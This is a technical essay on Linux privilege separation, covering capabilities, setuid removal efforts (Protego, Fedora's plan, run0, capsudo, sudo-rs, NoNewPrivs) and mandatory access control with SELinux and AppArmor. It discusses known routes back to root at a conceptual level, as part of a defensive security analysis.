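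The separation is not complete, because some attacks on the kernel go through a privileged program. *Surviving the surge of new Linux LPE* (Huon, 2026) describes servers at the security firm Synacktiv on which only a group of administrators may run su or sudo. That restriction blocked the published exploit for Copy Fail. It also blocked the main attack on CrackArmor, a set of flaws in AppArmor, a Linux module for mandatory access control. The CrackArmor attack used su as a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Huon calls the restriction just a mitigation, since the kernel flaw remains and an attacker might use another setuid program instead. On Debian, the next update of su or sudo restores the old permissions unless the administrator has registered an exception.

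A more direct defence is to let programs reach less of the kernel. Linux comes with hundreds of optional modules and loads many of them automatically when a program asks for something they provide. Huon suggests blocking new modules once the machine has started, which would keep out rarely used code, such as the parts behind Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, unless it was already loaded. Working out which modules to load beforehand takes trial and error. A program that needs a missing module fails, often with a misleading message that a file does not exist, and the module can't be loaded until the machine restarts.

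Some efforts to reduce the need for root have had the opposite effect. A user namespace lets an ordinary user create an enclosed environment and act as root inside it, without any power over the rest of the machine. Huon points out that this also lets ordinary users reach kernel code, some of it flawed, that only the real root could reach before.

Giving each customer or task a virtual machine with its own kernel adds a second barrier, because root in one virtual machine is not root on the host. That barrier is also software, and both Januscape and the AMD flaw in Alsawaf's list were ways to get past it.

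## Can root be split into smaller privileges?

Linux divides root's powers into named pieces called capabilities. In the course slides *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces*, Kerrisk (2025) counted 41 of them in version 6.13. One of them, CAP_SYS_TIME, lets a process set the clock. The kernel checks whether the process holds this capability, rather than whether its user ID is 0. A program with only this capability cannot read other users' files, so an attacker who takes it over should gain much less power than root has.

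### The POSIX draft

The design comes from an attempt to standardise Unix security. In the 1980s the US government wanted Unix systems that met level B2 of its evaluation criteria, which included least privilege. Theodore Ts'o, a Linux kernel developer, recalled the slogan "B2 by '92" in *Government-Issue UNIX?* (Ts'o, 2025). A working group of the IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the POSIX standards, drafted the necessary interfaces as POSIX.1e.

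The last version, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Information Technology* (1997), named 22 capabilities. Half covered ordinary privileged operations, such as changing a file's owner or stopping someone else's process. The rest were for optional features for auditing and for labelling data by sensitivity. Each capability was meant to override only one restriction.

The IEEE then withdrew the draft. Casey Schaufler, its last technical editor, had to request this himself. In the Usenet exchange *Posix.1e?* (Peter and Schaufler, 2002), he explained that only SGI and IBM still cared enough to work on it, and IBM would not pay for travel. The source text had also disappeared for a year, and the group recovered only part of it. Jason Zions, who chaired another POSIX group, wrote in *Re: Security extensions to Posix* (Zions, 1999) that vendors already had incompatible interfaces of their own, and that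 the few customers who used them would not spend much. Ts'o agrees that demand was missing, and doubts that a safer ping command would have persuaded anyone to switch from Solaris to AIX.

Linux adopted the draft's capabilities anyway, in version 2.2 in 1999, but administrators could not attach them to a program file until version 2.6.24 in 2008. Before then, a program had to start as root and give up the capabilities it didn't need, so a bug in the code that ran before it did this still exposed all of root's privileges.

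### How a program gets its capabilities

A Linux process has five sets of capabilities:

- The permitted set contains the capabilities the process may use. If it drops one, it can regain it only by starting a program that grants it.
- The effective set contains those that are switched on, and it is the only set the kernel consults when it checks a request.
- The inheritable set contains those the process can pass to a program it starts, provided that program's file lists them too.
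- The bounding set limits what a program file can grant.
- The ambient set contains those that pass to ordinary programs whose files have no capabilities of their own.

A program file can have a permitted set and an inheritable set, plus a single "effective" bit. When a process starts a program, the kernel combines the process's sets with the file's. The rules in *capabilities(7)* amount to the following, where "old" marks the process's sets before the change and "new" marks them afterwards:

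```
new ambient     = empty if the file is privileged, else old ambient
new permitted   = (old inheritable ∩ file inheritable)
                  ∪ (file permitted ∩ old bounding)
                  ∪ new ambient
new effective   = new permitted if the file's effective bit is on,
                  else new ambient
new inheritable = old inheritable
new bounding    = old bounding
```

"∩" means the capabilities in both sets, and "∪" means those in either. A file is "privileged" if it has capabilities or if its setuid or setgid bit is set.

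The ping program, which tests whether another computer answers, is the usual example. It needs raw sockets, which let a program build network packets itself, and the capability for those is CAP_NET_RAW. Ping was traditionally setuid root. An administrator can instead put CAP_NET_RAW in the file's permitted set and turn on its effective bit. Suppose Alice starts ping from a shell whose bounding set is full and whose other sets are empty:

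1. The file has capabilities, so the new ambient set is empty.
2. For the permitted set, the first term is empty because neither inheritable set contains anything. The second is CAP_NET_RAW, which is in both the file's permitted set and the bounding set. The third is the empty ambient set. The result is CAP_NET_RAW alone.
3. The file's effective bit is on, so the effective set is also CAP_NET_RAW.
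4. The inheritable and bounding sets stay as they were.

If an attacker takes over ping and makes it start a shell, the kernel repeats the calculation. The shell's file has no capabilities, so every term is empty and the new shell can do only what Alice could already do. Serge Hallyn, who maintains this part of the kernel, called this an advantage over setuid root in a comment on the news site LWN, *CAP_SYS_ADMIN* (Hallyn, 2012). The attacker can still use raw sockets from inside ping, for example to capture network traffic.

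If an administrator has removed CAP_NET_RAW from the bounding set, step 2 gives an empty permitted set. The kernel then refuses to start ping, because a program not written to use capabilities may behave dangerously without a privilege it needs. Sendmail, for example, failed to drop root because it was missing a privilege.

The inheritable set is for cases where a privilege depends on both the person and the program. Linux Journal's *Making Root Unprivileged* describes how to let certain users change the priority of other people's tasks. The administrator must add CAP_SYS_NICE both to those users' inheritable sets at login and to the inheritable set of the renice program, because neither is enough alone.

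Linux had no ambient capability set until version 4.3. Before that, an ordinary user's process lost its capabilities when it ran a program file that had none. One reader wrote in LWN's *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"* that he had spent hours trying to give his Java program access to restricted network ports, without success.

The rules also include an exception for root. When a process with user number 0 starts a program, the kernel treats the file's permitted and inheritable sets as full, so the process normally gets every capability. This keeps old software working, but it also lets a root process regain a dropped capability by starting another program. A process can switch this exception off for itself and its descendants, but user number 0 still owns the system's program files and can rewrite them. So a program must also stop running as root to gain much from capabilities.

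### The catch-all

One capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so much that Michael Kerrisk, who then maintained the Linux manual pages, called it "the new root". In *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, the article Hallyn was commenting on, Kerrisk (2012) counted 1,167 uses of capabilities in the Linux 3.2 source code, of which 451, or 39%, were CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Without device drivers and code for unusual processors, which might have inflated the figure, the share was 30%, compared with 16% in Linux 2.2, the first version with capabilities. He repeated the full count for Linux 5.2 in August 2019 and found a share of just over 45%, which LWN published.

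These figures show that the catch-all grew faster than the rest, but they count lines of code, so they don't measure how often programs need the capability or how dangerous each use is. Kerrisk blamed the way people develop Linux. Nobody coordinates which capability should govern a new feature, so developers choose from a list that has few explanations. A developer who knows that system administrators will use the feature is likely to choose "SYS_ADMIN" because of its name.

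The idea of a catch-all capability is older than Linux's version. In *Re: RFC: capabilities(7)*, a message to Kerrisk and other kernel developers, Schaufler (2016) recalled that the POSIX group wanted its systems to pass government evaluations of how they enforced a security policy. The easiest way was to put every privileged operation unrelated to the policy into a single capability and tell the evaluators they could ignore it. The last POSIX draft has no such capability, but it lets each system add its own.

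Kerrisk had asked for comments on some advice to developers, including a warning to avoid CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Schaufler disagreed with the warning because he thought a program that uses one administrative feature will probably use others. Kerrisk replied with a list of what the capability allowed, which included attaching disks, changing the machine's name, typing characters into another user's terminal, and forging a process's number in messages to other programs. It is hard to think of a program that needs all of these, so Kerrisk's warning seems right. But both men opposed creating a capability for each feature. Schaufler thought that would produce thousands of capabilities, when it was "hard enough to get developers to use a coarse set".

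### Routes back to root

Many of the narrower capabilities can still be used to gain full root access. Brad Spengler, the developer of the grsecurity patches for Linux security, examined all 35 capabilities in Linux 2.6.37 and concluded in *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2011) that 19 were equivalent to root. Sixteen of the routes he described worked on systems generally, and three depended on the machine's configuration.

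CAP_CHOWN, for instance, lets a process change the owner of any file. An attacker who has it can take ownership of the file of scrambled passwords and replace root's. Even CAP_SYS_TTY_CONFIG, which covers the settings of text terminals, lets an attacker briefly change the keyboard layout on an administrator's terminal, so that the administrator types one command and the machine runs another.

Spengler then examined one of his own machines. Nine services, including the web server, the mail server and the remote-login program, needed some capability after they had started, and each needed at least one of the 19. This was one machine in 2011, and he noted that a well-designed service may keep the privileged part away from the network. An attacker usually has to run his own code inside the program to follow these routes, so Spengler wanted protections against that alongside capabilities.

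One LWN reader defended capabilities on different grounds, arguing that they can prevent accidents. A backup program with permission to read every file but not to write any can't overwrite one by mistake, even if an attacker could use the same permission to read a secret key and gain root.

Splitting Linux capabilities further would not remove most of Spengler's routes, because capabilities divide root's power by operation and most of them apply to every object on the machine. The passwd program needs to write to only one or two files, but CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, the capability that lets it ignore their permission bits, also lets it ignore those of every other file. Root's row in the access matrix would also have to be divided by column, where each column is an object, and a list of 41 capabilities does not identify individual files.

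### Later repairs

Kernel developers have since moved some powers out of CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Linux 2.6.37 added CAP_SYSLOG for reading kernel messages. *A crop of new capabilities* (Corbet, 2020) describes two more that Linux 5.8 was about to add. CAP_PERFMON lets a process measure the performance of the whole system. CAP_BPF covers small programs that users load into the kernel, which checks them before running them.

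CAP_BPF does little by itself. A process also needs CAP_PERFMON to load most BPF programs that trace the system, and CAP_NET_ADMIN to load most networking ones. It still needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN to list the programs that all users have loaded. Ordinary users could once load some kinds of BPF program without any capability. But according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), attackers repeatedly exploited flaws in the kernel's BPF code, and its developers turned off unprivileged use by default.

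Linux 5.9 added CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE, for saving a running program and resuming it later, possibly on another machine. The resumed program may need its old process number, and before that only a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN could choose one. Administrators were reluctant to grant such a broad privilege for such a small task. According to Corbet, some people used a setuid helper instead, some created and killed processes rapidly until they got the right number, and some Java developers removed the check from their kernels.

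In each case, processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN kept the old power. Corbet explained that removing performance monitoring from CAP_SYS_ADMIN would probably break existing systems. The BPF developers at first planned to stop accepting CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but the code they merged still accepts it. The new capabilities therefore help only where somebody changes a program's settings to use them.

In the 2020 discussion, Schaufler said that splitting CAP_SYS_ADMIN properly would yield hundreds of capabilities, which nobody could manage. Ts'o complained in 2025 that the existing capabilities were too coarse, but he also thought experience had shown that adjusting large numbers of them was unworkable. He accepted that simple cases such as ping benefit. Capabilities can be both too coarse and too numerous, because an attacker needs only one of them and administrators have to understand the whole list.

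### Root inside a user namespace

User namespaces instead give a program all of root's capabilities, but only over a private part of the system. The kernel keeps a table that translates user numbers, so Alice can create a namespace in which her process has number 0 while the rest of the machine still treats it as number 1000. Inside the namespace, the process can set up its own network or arrange its own view of the files. It can't set the machine's clock or load a kernel module, because those affect the whole machine. Since Linux 3.8, a process has needed no capabilities to create a user namespace.

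Browsers use user namespaces to sandbox web pages without a setuid helper, and container tools use them to run software that expects to be root. Many containers still run without them, so root in the container is also user 0 on the host. Docker reduces the risk by withholding some capabilities. *Analysis of Docker Security* (2015) listed the capabilities for loading kernel modules, changing the clock and configuring process accounting among those withheld by default.

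Few people trim the defaults further. In *KubeCap*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 150 open-source projects for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Of these, 112 had no capability settings, and only 29 had a setting that dropped every default capability. Their tool works out which system calls a program can reach, and uses a language model to extract from the kernel's code which capabilities those calls need. On ten projects, it removed an average of 55% of the capabilities. That figure counts every capability equally, so it is hard to tell how many routes back to root the tool closed. But it does suggest that many unneeded capabilities remain because finding out what a program needs takes work.

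User namespaces are disputed because, as Huon warned, they open flawed kernel code to ordinary users. Developers may have written some of that code assuming its callers were trustworthy. Liu and colleagues cite CVE-2020-14386, a 2020 flaw in the code for capturing network packets. An attacker needed CAP_NET_RAW, but only in the network namespace where the attack took place. An ordinary user could get that capability by creating a user namespace and a private network inside it.

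Forbidding ordinary users to create namespaces closes this route but also takes away the sandboxes. Debian kept the feature off by default until 2021, when version 11 turned it on so that browsers and container managers could confine untrusted code without root or a setuid helper.

As a compromise, Ubuntu has used the AppArmor module since version 24.04 to restrict user namespaces by program. A program without a suitable AppArmor profile can create a user namespace but gets no capabilities in it. In March 2025 Qualys published three ways around this restriction, each using the permission of a program that Ubuntu had approved. A later AppArmor flaw, CVE-2026-23268, let an ordinary user get a privileged program to change AppArmor's rules, much as in the CrackArmor attack. *OESA-2026-3704* (2026), a security bulletin from the Linux distribution openEuler, lists bypassing the namespace restriction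 among the flaw's consequences.

The restriction probably stops some attacks, since an attacker who gets past it still needs a flaw in the kernel. But Ubuntu now has to maintain a list of approved programs, and an attacker can bypass the restriction through any program on the list that will run their code.

### Solaris, UnixWare and Windows

Solaris 10, released in 2005, also divides the administrator's power into privileges much like those of Linux, with two useful differences. Ordinary processes start with a few basic privileges, such as the right to start other programs, and can give those up too. Solaris also blocks some of the ways a process could use a single privilege to regain full root power. A process with the privilege to write to other people's files can't use it on a file that root owns unless it has every other privilege as well. This rule would block several of the attacks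 Spengler described, but it also means that a program that needs to write to one of root's files must have full power again.

UnixWare, a commercial descendant of AT&T's Unix, replaced the single superuser privilege with a list of separate privileges. According to SCO, System V Release 4 and earlier versions used the all-or-nothing scheme. In UnixWare 7, an administrator can attach privileges to a program file, either as fixed grants or as privileges the program may inherit.

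Windows attaches its privileges mainly to accounts. When a user logs in, the system creates a token listing the account's privileges, most of which stay off until a program enables them. Several let a user take complete control of the machine, as on Linux. Someone with the privilege to debug any program can take over a system program, and someone allowed to load device drivers can put code in the kernel.

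Kerrisk had blamed uncoordinated development for the state of the Linux list. An LWN reader who remembered VMS, a commercial system of the 1980s with similar privileges, doubted that coordination would have helped much. He wrote that a single company had presumably managed the VMS design centrally, yet its privileges still overlapped and were oddly divided. He thought it hopeless to try to ensure that no privilege on such a list was equivalent to full root.

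## What does it take to remove setuid programs from a working Linux system?

Setuid programs exist because the kernel's rules are often stricter than administrators want. The kernel lets a process attach a disk only if it has root's powers, but most administrators would let an ordinary user attach a USB stick. The mount program therefore runs as root, checks that the administrator allows the user's request, and passes it to the kernel. Anyone who removes mount's setuid bit has to move that check somewhere else, or ordinary users can no longer attach USB sticks. Engineers have tried moving such checks into the kernel and into services that already run as root.

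### Protego

*Practical Techniques to Obviate Setuid-to-Root Binaries* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, Stony Brook University, 2014) measured what the kernel approach requires, using a prototype called Protego. The work started from survey data on about 2.6 million Ubuntu and Debian machines. On about 89.5% of them, the only setuid-root programs were the 28 most common ones. Those 28 needed root mainly for eight system calls, plus a few protected files and devices.

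A Linux capability check looks at who is making a request. The setuid programs mostly checked what the request would affect, such as which disk Alice wanted to attach and where. Protego, which extends the AppArmor module, made the kernel check this as well:

| Program | What it lets ordinary users do | Protego's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| mount | Attach the disks that the administrator has listed | The kernel holds the same list and compares each request with it |
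| ping | Send harmless test packets | Anyone may open a raw socket, but firewall rules block unsafe packets |
| Mail servers | Receive mail on a reserved network port | The kernel reserves each such port for one program run by one user |
| sudo | Run certain commands as another user | The kernel checks the sudo rules before it changes the user number |
| passwd | Change their own entry in the password file | Each user owns a separate file containing only that entry |

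The passwd program needed six Linux capabilities, including CAP_SYS_ADMIN. After Jain and colleagues split the password file, it needed only ordinary file permissions. Other software still relied on the old shared file, so they wrote a service that copies each change into it.

Sudo was harder because it changes its user ID in one system call and starts the command in another. Protego's rules depend on the command, so Protego reports success for the first call without changing anything and applies the rules at the second. A forbidden command therefore fails later than before, though the programs the researchers tried handled this.

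All this took 715 lines of kernel code, of which 200 enforced the rules and the rest connected them to the kernel and its firewall. Outside the kernel, the team wrote a 400-line service to watch the configuration files and adapted 1,200 lines of existing login code to check passwords. Small edits to other programs brought the total to 2,598 lines. About 15,000 lines in the setuid programs no longer ran as root, a net reduction of about 12,700 lines of privileged code.

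Protego slowed the system slightly. Compiling a Linux kernel took 1.4% longer, and a web server was 2–4% slower. The largest slowdown, 7.4%, was in a network test, because Protego applies its firewall rules to every outgoing packet and the comparison machine had no such rules.

Jain and colleagues also looked up 618 published flaws in the 28 programs. Forty of these had let attackers become root, and all 40 were in code that Protego runs without privilege. This is good evidence about the old bugs, but not about bugs in the new kernel code, where a mistake would do more damage. The team didn't test the 91 less common setuid programs, but judged from the documentation that 77 of them used interfaces Protego already covered.

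Their survey also suggests that removing setuid programs is a continuing job. Ubuntu had dropped roughly 30 packages with setuid-root programs since 2008, but in three years it had also gained 21 such programs based on new code. When a kernel feature is new, nobody is sure which uses of it are safe, and a setuid program is easier to correct than the kernel. Distributions were also still shipping a setuid terminal-setup program that the kernel had made unnecessary 17 years earlier.

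### Fedora's plan of 2010

Fedora had already tried a method that needed no new kernel code. In October 2010 Daniel Walsh, a Red Hat engineer, proposed replacing the setuid bit with Linux capabilities wherever possible. Each package's maintainer would work out which capabilities a program needed, attach them to its file and test the result. *Replace setuid apps where possible with file capabilities* exempted su and sudo from the start. A comment on Red Hat Bugzilla explained that an administrator who becomes root needs all the capabilities.

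Walsh's example was newrole, which changes a user's role under SELinux, Fedora's system of mandatory access control. Its job required only one capability, for writing audit records. As a setuid program, it also needed a second capability to stop being root and a third to give up its remaining powers. If it never became root, Walsh could delete the code for both steps and grant only the audit capability.

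Other programs benefited less. The proposed change for the X server, which draws the graphical desktop, gave it CAP_SYS_ADMIN, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE and direct access to hardware. In the LWN comment *Fedora to (try to) remove setuid files for F15*, kevinm (2010) quoted a participant in a Fedora meeting who called either of the first two "trivially equivalent to root".

Replacing setuid with a file capability might have made even ping, the standard example, less safe. In *filesystem capabilities*, Solar Designer (2010) pointed out that the setuid version opened its socket in a few lines of code and then dropped root, but had no code for dropping a capability. With CAP_NET_RAW on its file, hundreds of lines of ping and thousands of lines of library code would run with that capability. An attacker who took over ping would get much less than root, but would have far more code in which to look for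 a bug. Solar Designer suggested adding a socket type to the kernel that could send only ping's kind of packet, so that ping would need no privilege. Linux added one in 2011.

In January 2011 Matthew Miller, a Fedora contributor, cited Spengler's list of capabilities that lead back to root, 20 out of 35 by his count. He proposed leaving the setuid bit on any program that needed one of them, because administrators already knew that setuid programs were dangerous, but a short list of capabilities might falsely reassure them. Steve Grubb, who wrote tools for managing capabilities, answered that keeping the bit would give the program all of root's powers from the start. Both points seem right, but Grubb's holds only if administrators don't become less careful because the setuid bit is gone.

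*Remove all SETUID apps from the distribution* (Walsh, 2010), the plan's tracking page, also records trouble with tools that had nothing to do with privilege. Prelink, which makes programs start faster, stripped the capabilities from any file it modified. Tmpfs, a file system held in memory, could not store capabilities. One developer used it to rebuild Fedora's 10,000 packages, and his rebuild time rose from under 24 hours to four days. A commenter on the plan's discussion page (Fedora, 2010) objected that the usual command for listing files did not show capabilities, which made auditing harder. Backup tools and administrators' manuals also needed checking.

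Walsh's original test for completion was to install every Fedora package and check that no setuid programs remained. In April 2011 he moved the unfinished cases to the next release and marked the plan 100% complete.

Openwall, a small Linux distribution for servers led by Solar Designer, had by then removed every setuid-root program from its default installation without using file capabilities. It changed how the system stored passwords and expected administrators to log in as root directly instead of using su or sudo. Each administrator could have a separate account with root's powers, so the logs still showed who had done what. This required new habits as well as new code, and Solar Designer acknowledged that it would be trickier on desktops.

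### run0

Another reader of the LWN article, nelhage (2010), wanted to abolish both setuid and file capabilities. Instead, a service would decide which programs should get a privilege and give them access through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The run0 command, released in 2024, is close to this idea. It is part of systemd, the software that starts and supervises services on most Linux distributions.

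When Alice types run0 followed by a command, four things happen:

1. The run0 program starts with her ordinary powers and sends systemd a request.
2. Polkit, a separate service that holds rules about who may do what, asks for a password and decides whether to allow the request.
3. If it does, systemd opens a new root session.
4. Systemd starts the command there as a temporary service and connects it to her terminal.

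A privileged program started with sudo inherits settings and open channels from Alice. With run0, systemd starts the command in a known state, which should prevent accidents like those at Johns Hopkins.

In *Sudo and its alternatives*, bluca (2024), a systemd developer commenting on LWN, put the prototype at about 200 lines on top of an existing command. Another reader replied that the danger was in the large body of software those lines depended on, not in the lines themselves. Bluca answered that nearly every Linux system already ran that software. This is a fair reply for someone who keeps polkit either way, but polkit has had serious flaws too, including the one in pkexec.

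Fedora users who tried run0 reported problems in the thread *Replacing sudo & pkexec with run0, experiments and issues*, including a file-copying script that SELinux blocked and graphical programs that would not start. One user had found earlier that removing sudo broke the shutdown button in the KDE desktop. Another pointed out that run0 accepts different options from sudo and doesn't read sudo's rules, so anyone with local rules would have to rewrite them for polkit.

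Removing sudo may also protect a personal machine less than it seems to. *sudo without a setuid binary or SSH over a UNIX socket* explains how to replace sudo with SSH, the standard program for remote logins, within one machine. It acknowledges that any program running as the user could then become root if it could use the user's SSH key. But it argues that such a program can already become root on most developers' machines, by replacing the user's "sudo" command with a fake one and waiting for the user to run it. In its view, real protection would also require working from an account that can't become root.

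### capsudo

Ariadne Conill's capsudo, which LWN covered in December 2025, also uses local sockets but has no central set of rules. The administrator creates a socket for a privileged operation, and anyone who can open the socket can invoke that operation. The permissions on the socket's directory determine who can open it. The socket works somewhat like an object capability, the kind of unforgeable ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder defined.

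The resemblance is only partial if access depends on Alice's account, because every program she runs can then open the same sockets. To avoid this, she would have to start each program in an environment that contains only the sockets it needs. NYKevin (2025), in *run0 vs capsudo?*, thought it unfair to compare the two tools, because run0 is a thin layer over systemd, which can do most of the work. Capsudo is still new, and there is little evidence of how it works in practice.

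### Forbidding new privileges everywhere

Linux has a flag called no_new_privs that stops a process from gaining privileges when it starts another program. The process's descendants inherit the flag and cannot clear it. If Alice's shell has the flag, a setuid program still starts but runs with only her privileges. Systemd can set the flag for the whole machine at boot, which keeps every setuid program from gaining privileges, including any that the administrator has overlooked.

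Everything that depended on those programs then needs a replacement. *SUID-less NixOS / NoNewPrivileges* describes how far one developer had got by 2026 on NixOS, a distribution that builds the whole system from configuration files:

| Task | Old setuid program | Replacement | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming root | sudo, su | run0 | Works, with a translator for scripts that call sudo |
| Checking passwords for polkit | polkit's helper | A service that starts on demand | In use, though it caused trouble with one desktop and a face-recognition login |
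| Running graphical tools as root | pkexec | run0 | Still installed by default, because too much software expects pkexec |
| Logging in and changing passwords | passwd and several helpers | account-utils, a new set of services | Awaiting review, and probably not ready for production |
| Attaching file systems that ordinary programs provide | fusermount3 | None | Unsolved, and Flatpak, a popular system for installing applications, needs it |

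Replacing the login programs means rewriting much of two old and widely used packages. The new services still run as root, so they remain part of the trusted computing base, but they accept only a fixed set of requests and don't inherit the caller's settings. Removing setuid programs also gives only limited protection against kernel flaws. Some recent flaws let attackers corrupt the kernel's copies of files, and although setuid programs were the easiest files to attack, corrupting the password file would have worked too.

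Thorsten Kukuk of SUSE, who started account-utils, has led similar work on openSUSE. An openSUSE project page describes a working prototype for servers that run containers, and lists the GNOME desktop, Kubernetes, virtual machines and central login services as still to be tested. Kukuk (2026) reported in October, in *Making NoNewPrivs the default*, that the flag already caused no problems for many uses but that some still failed. On both distributions, setuid programs are easier to remove from servers with few interactive users.

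### sudo-rs

The sudo-rs project keeps setuid but rewrites sudo in Rust, a programming language that rules out most memory errors. Sudo's original author estimated that such errors caused 30% of its serious bugs. In *Three years of Rusty sudo*, Schoolderman (2026) reported that the developers had not had to fix any memory-safety bugs in that time. They had published five security advisories for other mistakes, including one that let some users partly bypass the password check, and rated none as high severity.

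Much of sudo-rs's protection has come from leaving features out. *sudo-rs Headed to Ubuntu* notes that this helped when researchers disclosed two flaws in the original sudo in July 2025. One was the flaw in the option to treat another directory as the top of the file system. Sudo-rs also never emails the administrator about failed commands, and one version of the CrackArmor attack relied on such emails to gain root. Schoolderman says the team now puts leaving features out "front and center". The original sudo could gain some of the same protection by dropping the same features, without a rewrite.

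Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, announced in *Adopting sudo-rs By Default in Ubuntu 25.10* (2025) that Ubuntu would be the first major distribution to use sudo-rs by default. The developers of Cockpit, a web page for managing servers, replied under the announcement that their software no longer worked because sudo-rs lacked an option for getting the password from another program. They planned to tell users to reinstall the old sudo.

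Some administrators also had to change their rules. The original sudo lets a rule contain patterns, so one line can allow four particular variants of a mail command and nothing else. In March 2026, pabouk (2026) warned in *Merge from upstream "Add error messages on wildcards"* that without patterns, administrators would allow more than they needed to. A partial fix, recorded later that month on Ubuntu's bug tracker (Launchpad, 2026), accepts an asterisk at the end of a command. In November, the administrator Chris Siebenmann found that his narrow patterns still failed on Ubuntu 26.04. Holwerda (2026) complained in *The Ubuntu 26.04 Rust sudo is not compatible with standard sudo* that sudo-rs had kept the most dangerous wildcard and dropped the precise ones. Siebenmann could write four separate rules, but an administrator in a hurry might well use an asterisk instead.

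By late 2026, Ubuntu was the only large distribution discussed here to have replaced the original sudo by default. Its long-term release, 26.04, installs only sudo-rs, but users can switch back to the original. NixOS users can choose sudo-rs with one line of configuration, and run0 is always available. Debian, Fedora and Arch Linux offer sudo-rs as an extra package. It sometimes works only if the original stays installed, which leaves the machine with two setuid programs for becoming root instead of one. None of these distributions had removed setuid programs by default. The description of a June 2026 DevConf.CZ talk, *New security features in systemd* (2026), still included the question of whether installations without them were possible.

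### A million machines

Large organisations face a different problem from a person with one laptop. At FOSDEM, a European open-source conference, the Red Hat engineers Bokovoy and López (2026) described in *Reduce the attack surface or keep the compatibility* what their customers would need before they could stop using sudo. They knew of installations of FreeIPA, a system for managing accounts centrally, with up to a million machines and hundreds of thousands of sudo rules. Their evidence is anecdotal, because customers rarely discuss their systems in public, but few people are better placed to hear about such systems.

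The two replacements lacked different things:

| Need | run0 with polkit | sudo-rs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from a central server | Missing: reads only local files | Missing: reads only local files |
| General rules that cover many commands | Very limited | Limited wildcards, no regular expressions |
| A record of what people do after becoming root | Not discussed | Missing |
| Decisions based on the user's network login | Can fail, because polkit checks the password outside the user's session | Not discussed |

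Central rules matter most when machines are short-lived. In the recorded talk *Reduce attack surface or keep compatibility*, Bokovoy described cloud customers who might start and shut down 100,000 machines in a single day. Copying rule files to each machine before anybody logs in is possible but awkward. He also suspected that run0 had undiscovered faults in such settings, since nobody was using it there and reporting problems.

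Part of the problem is missing code. A plug-in that let sudo-rs fetch rules from a server would be a modest project, and the sudo-rs developers were willing to discuss one. But Schoolderman lists central rules, remote logging and recordings of whole sessions among the features his team deliberately left out to make it harder to attack. Large organisations use those features to control and audit their own administrators, so a sudo without them is less useful for catching an employee who misuses root.

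The rules are a larger obstacle. Even at one line per rule, a set of 100,000 rules is about 40 times as long as all the code written or changed for Protego. Protego's developers could read the old programs to find out what they were meant to allow, but many of the sudo rules have built up over decades, and the people who asked for them may have left. A program can translate a rule into polkit's format but can't determine whether anyone still needs it. Bokovoy said that the organisational problems outweigh the technical ones in these organisations. When someone in the audience asked whether administrators had a reason to choose sudo-rs yet, he suggested that those without central management might want to look at it.

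## What does it cost to write an access policy for every program?

Sudo rules control which commands a person may run as root but don't limit what a command does once it is running. Mandatory access control adds rules for the programs themselves. The most detailed system of this kind on Linux is SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux), which began at the US National Security Agency. SELinux labels every process and file, and the kernel allows only the access that a rule permits, even for processes running as root.

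### Reading one rule

Most SELinux rules use only one part of the label, the type. A process's type also has the name "domain". Ančincová, Gkioka and Čapek, in the *SELinux User's and Administrator's Guide*, use the Apache web server as their example. It runs in the domain httpd_t, and the pages of a website have the type httpd_sys_content_t. A simplified version of the rule that connects them looks like this:

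```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t : file { getattr open read };
```

| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| allow | Permit what follows; the kernel refuses anything that no rule permits |
| httpd_t | Applies to processes in the web server's domain |
| httpd_sys_content_t | Applies to objects with the website's type |
| file | Covers ordinary files, but not directories or network connections |
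| getattr open read | The process may look up the file's size and dates, open it and read it, but not change it |

This method is called type enforcement. In Lampson's access matrix, each domain would have a row and each type a column, so two programs that Alice runs can have different permissions.

Apache starts as root so that it can open port 80, then uses processes running under an ordinary account to answer requests. If an attacker takes over the part that still runs as root and tries to read Alice's diary, the ordinary permission check allows root to do so. SELinux then looks for a rule that lets httpd_t read files of type user_home_t, the usual type for files in home directories. Unless the administrator has switched on such a rule, the kernel refuses the request and logs the refusal.

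SELinux can restrict passwd in the same way. One rule lets passwd's domain write to files with the password file's type. In an example from Red Hat's *Analyzing SELinux denial messages*, the kernel stopped passwd from writing to a file in root's home directory. Linux capabilities can't distinguish between that file and the password file.

Even a small task needs several rules. *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* (Loscocco and Smalley, 2001) lists six that let an administrator load a kernel module with the insmod program. Three let the administrator's shell start insmod and move it into a domain that only insmod can enter. The other three let insmod use files the shell already has open, use the capability for loading modules, and notify the shell when it finishes. Loscocco and Smalley warned that the flexibility of such detailed rules made a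 policy correspondingly harder to manage.

### From the NSA to the Linux kernel

Earlier mandatory systems were mostly built around military secrecy and compared a person's clearance with a document's classification. Loscocco and Smalley thought this approach supported least privilege poorly, and it relied on trusted programs that worked outside the rules. The NSA and Secure Computing Corporation built two prototypes of a more flexible design, then moved it to a research operating system at the University of Utah. *The Flask Security Architecture* (Spencer, Smalley and colleagues, 1999) describes the resulting system, Flask, in which one component decides whether to allow each request, and the parts of the system that manage files, processes and network connections enforce its decisions. An administrator can therefore change the policy without changing the enforcement code.

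The NSA released SELinux in December 2000. Other groups had their own designs, and according to *Linux Security Modules*, such controls stayed out of mainstream systems because there was no agreement on a single design. The paper proposes a general framework that lets different modules add their own checks to the kernel. Linux has included the framework since version 2.6.

The checks take little computing time. In Loscocco and Smalley's tests, starting a program took 5% longer and copying a file in four-kilobyte pieces was 2% slower. The largest slowdown was in exchanging small messages between two processes, which took 18% longer.

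### AppArmor

AppArmor, the usual choice on Ubuntu and Debian, identifies files by path instead of by label. An administrator writes a profile for one program, with lines such as "/var/www/** r", which lets the program read everything under /var/www. Programs without a profile run as before. *Analysis of Docker Security* describes AppArmor's learning mode, in which the kernel allows violations but logs them, and the administrator can use the log to write a profile.

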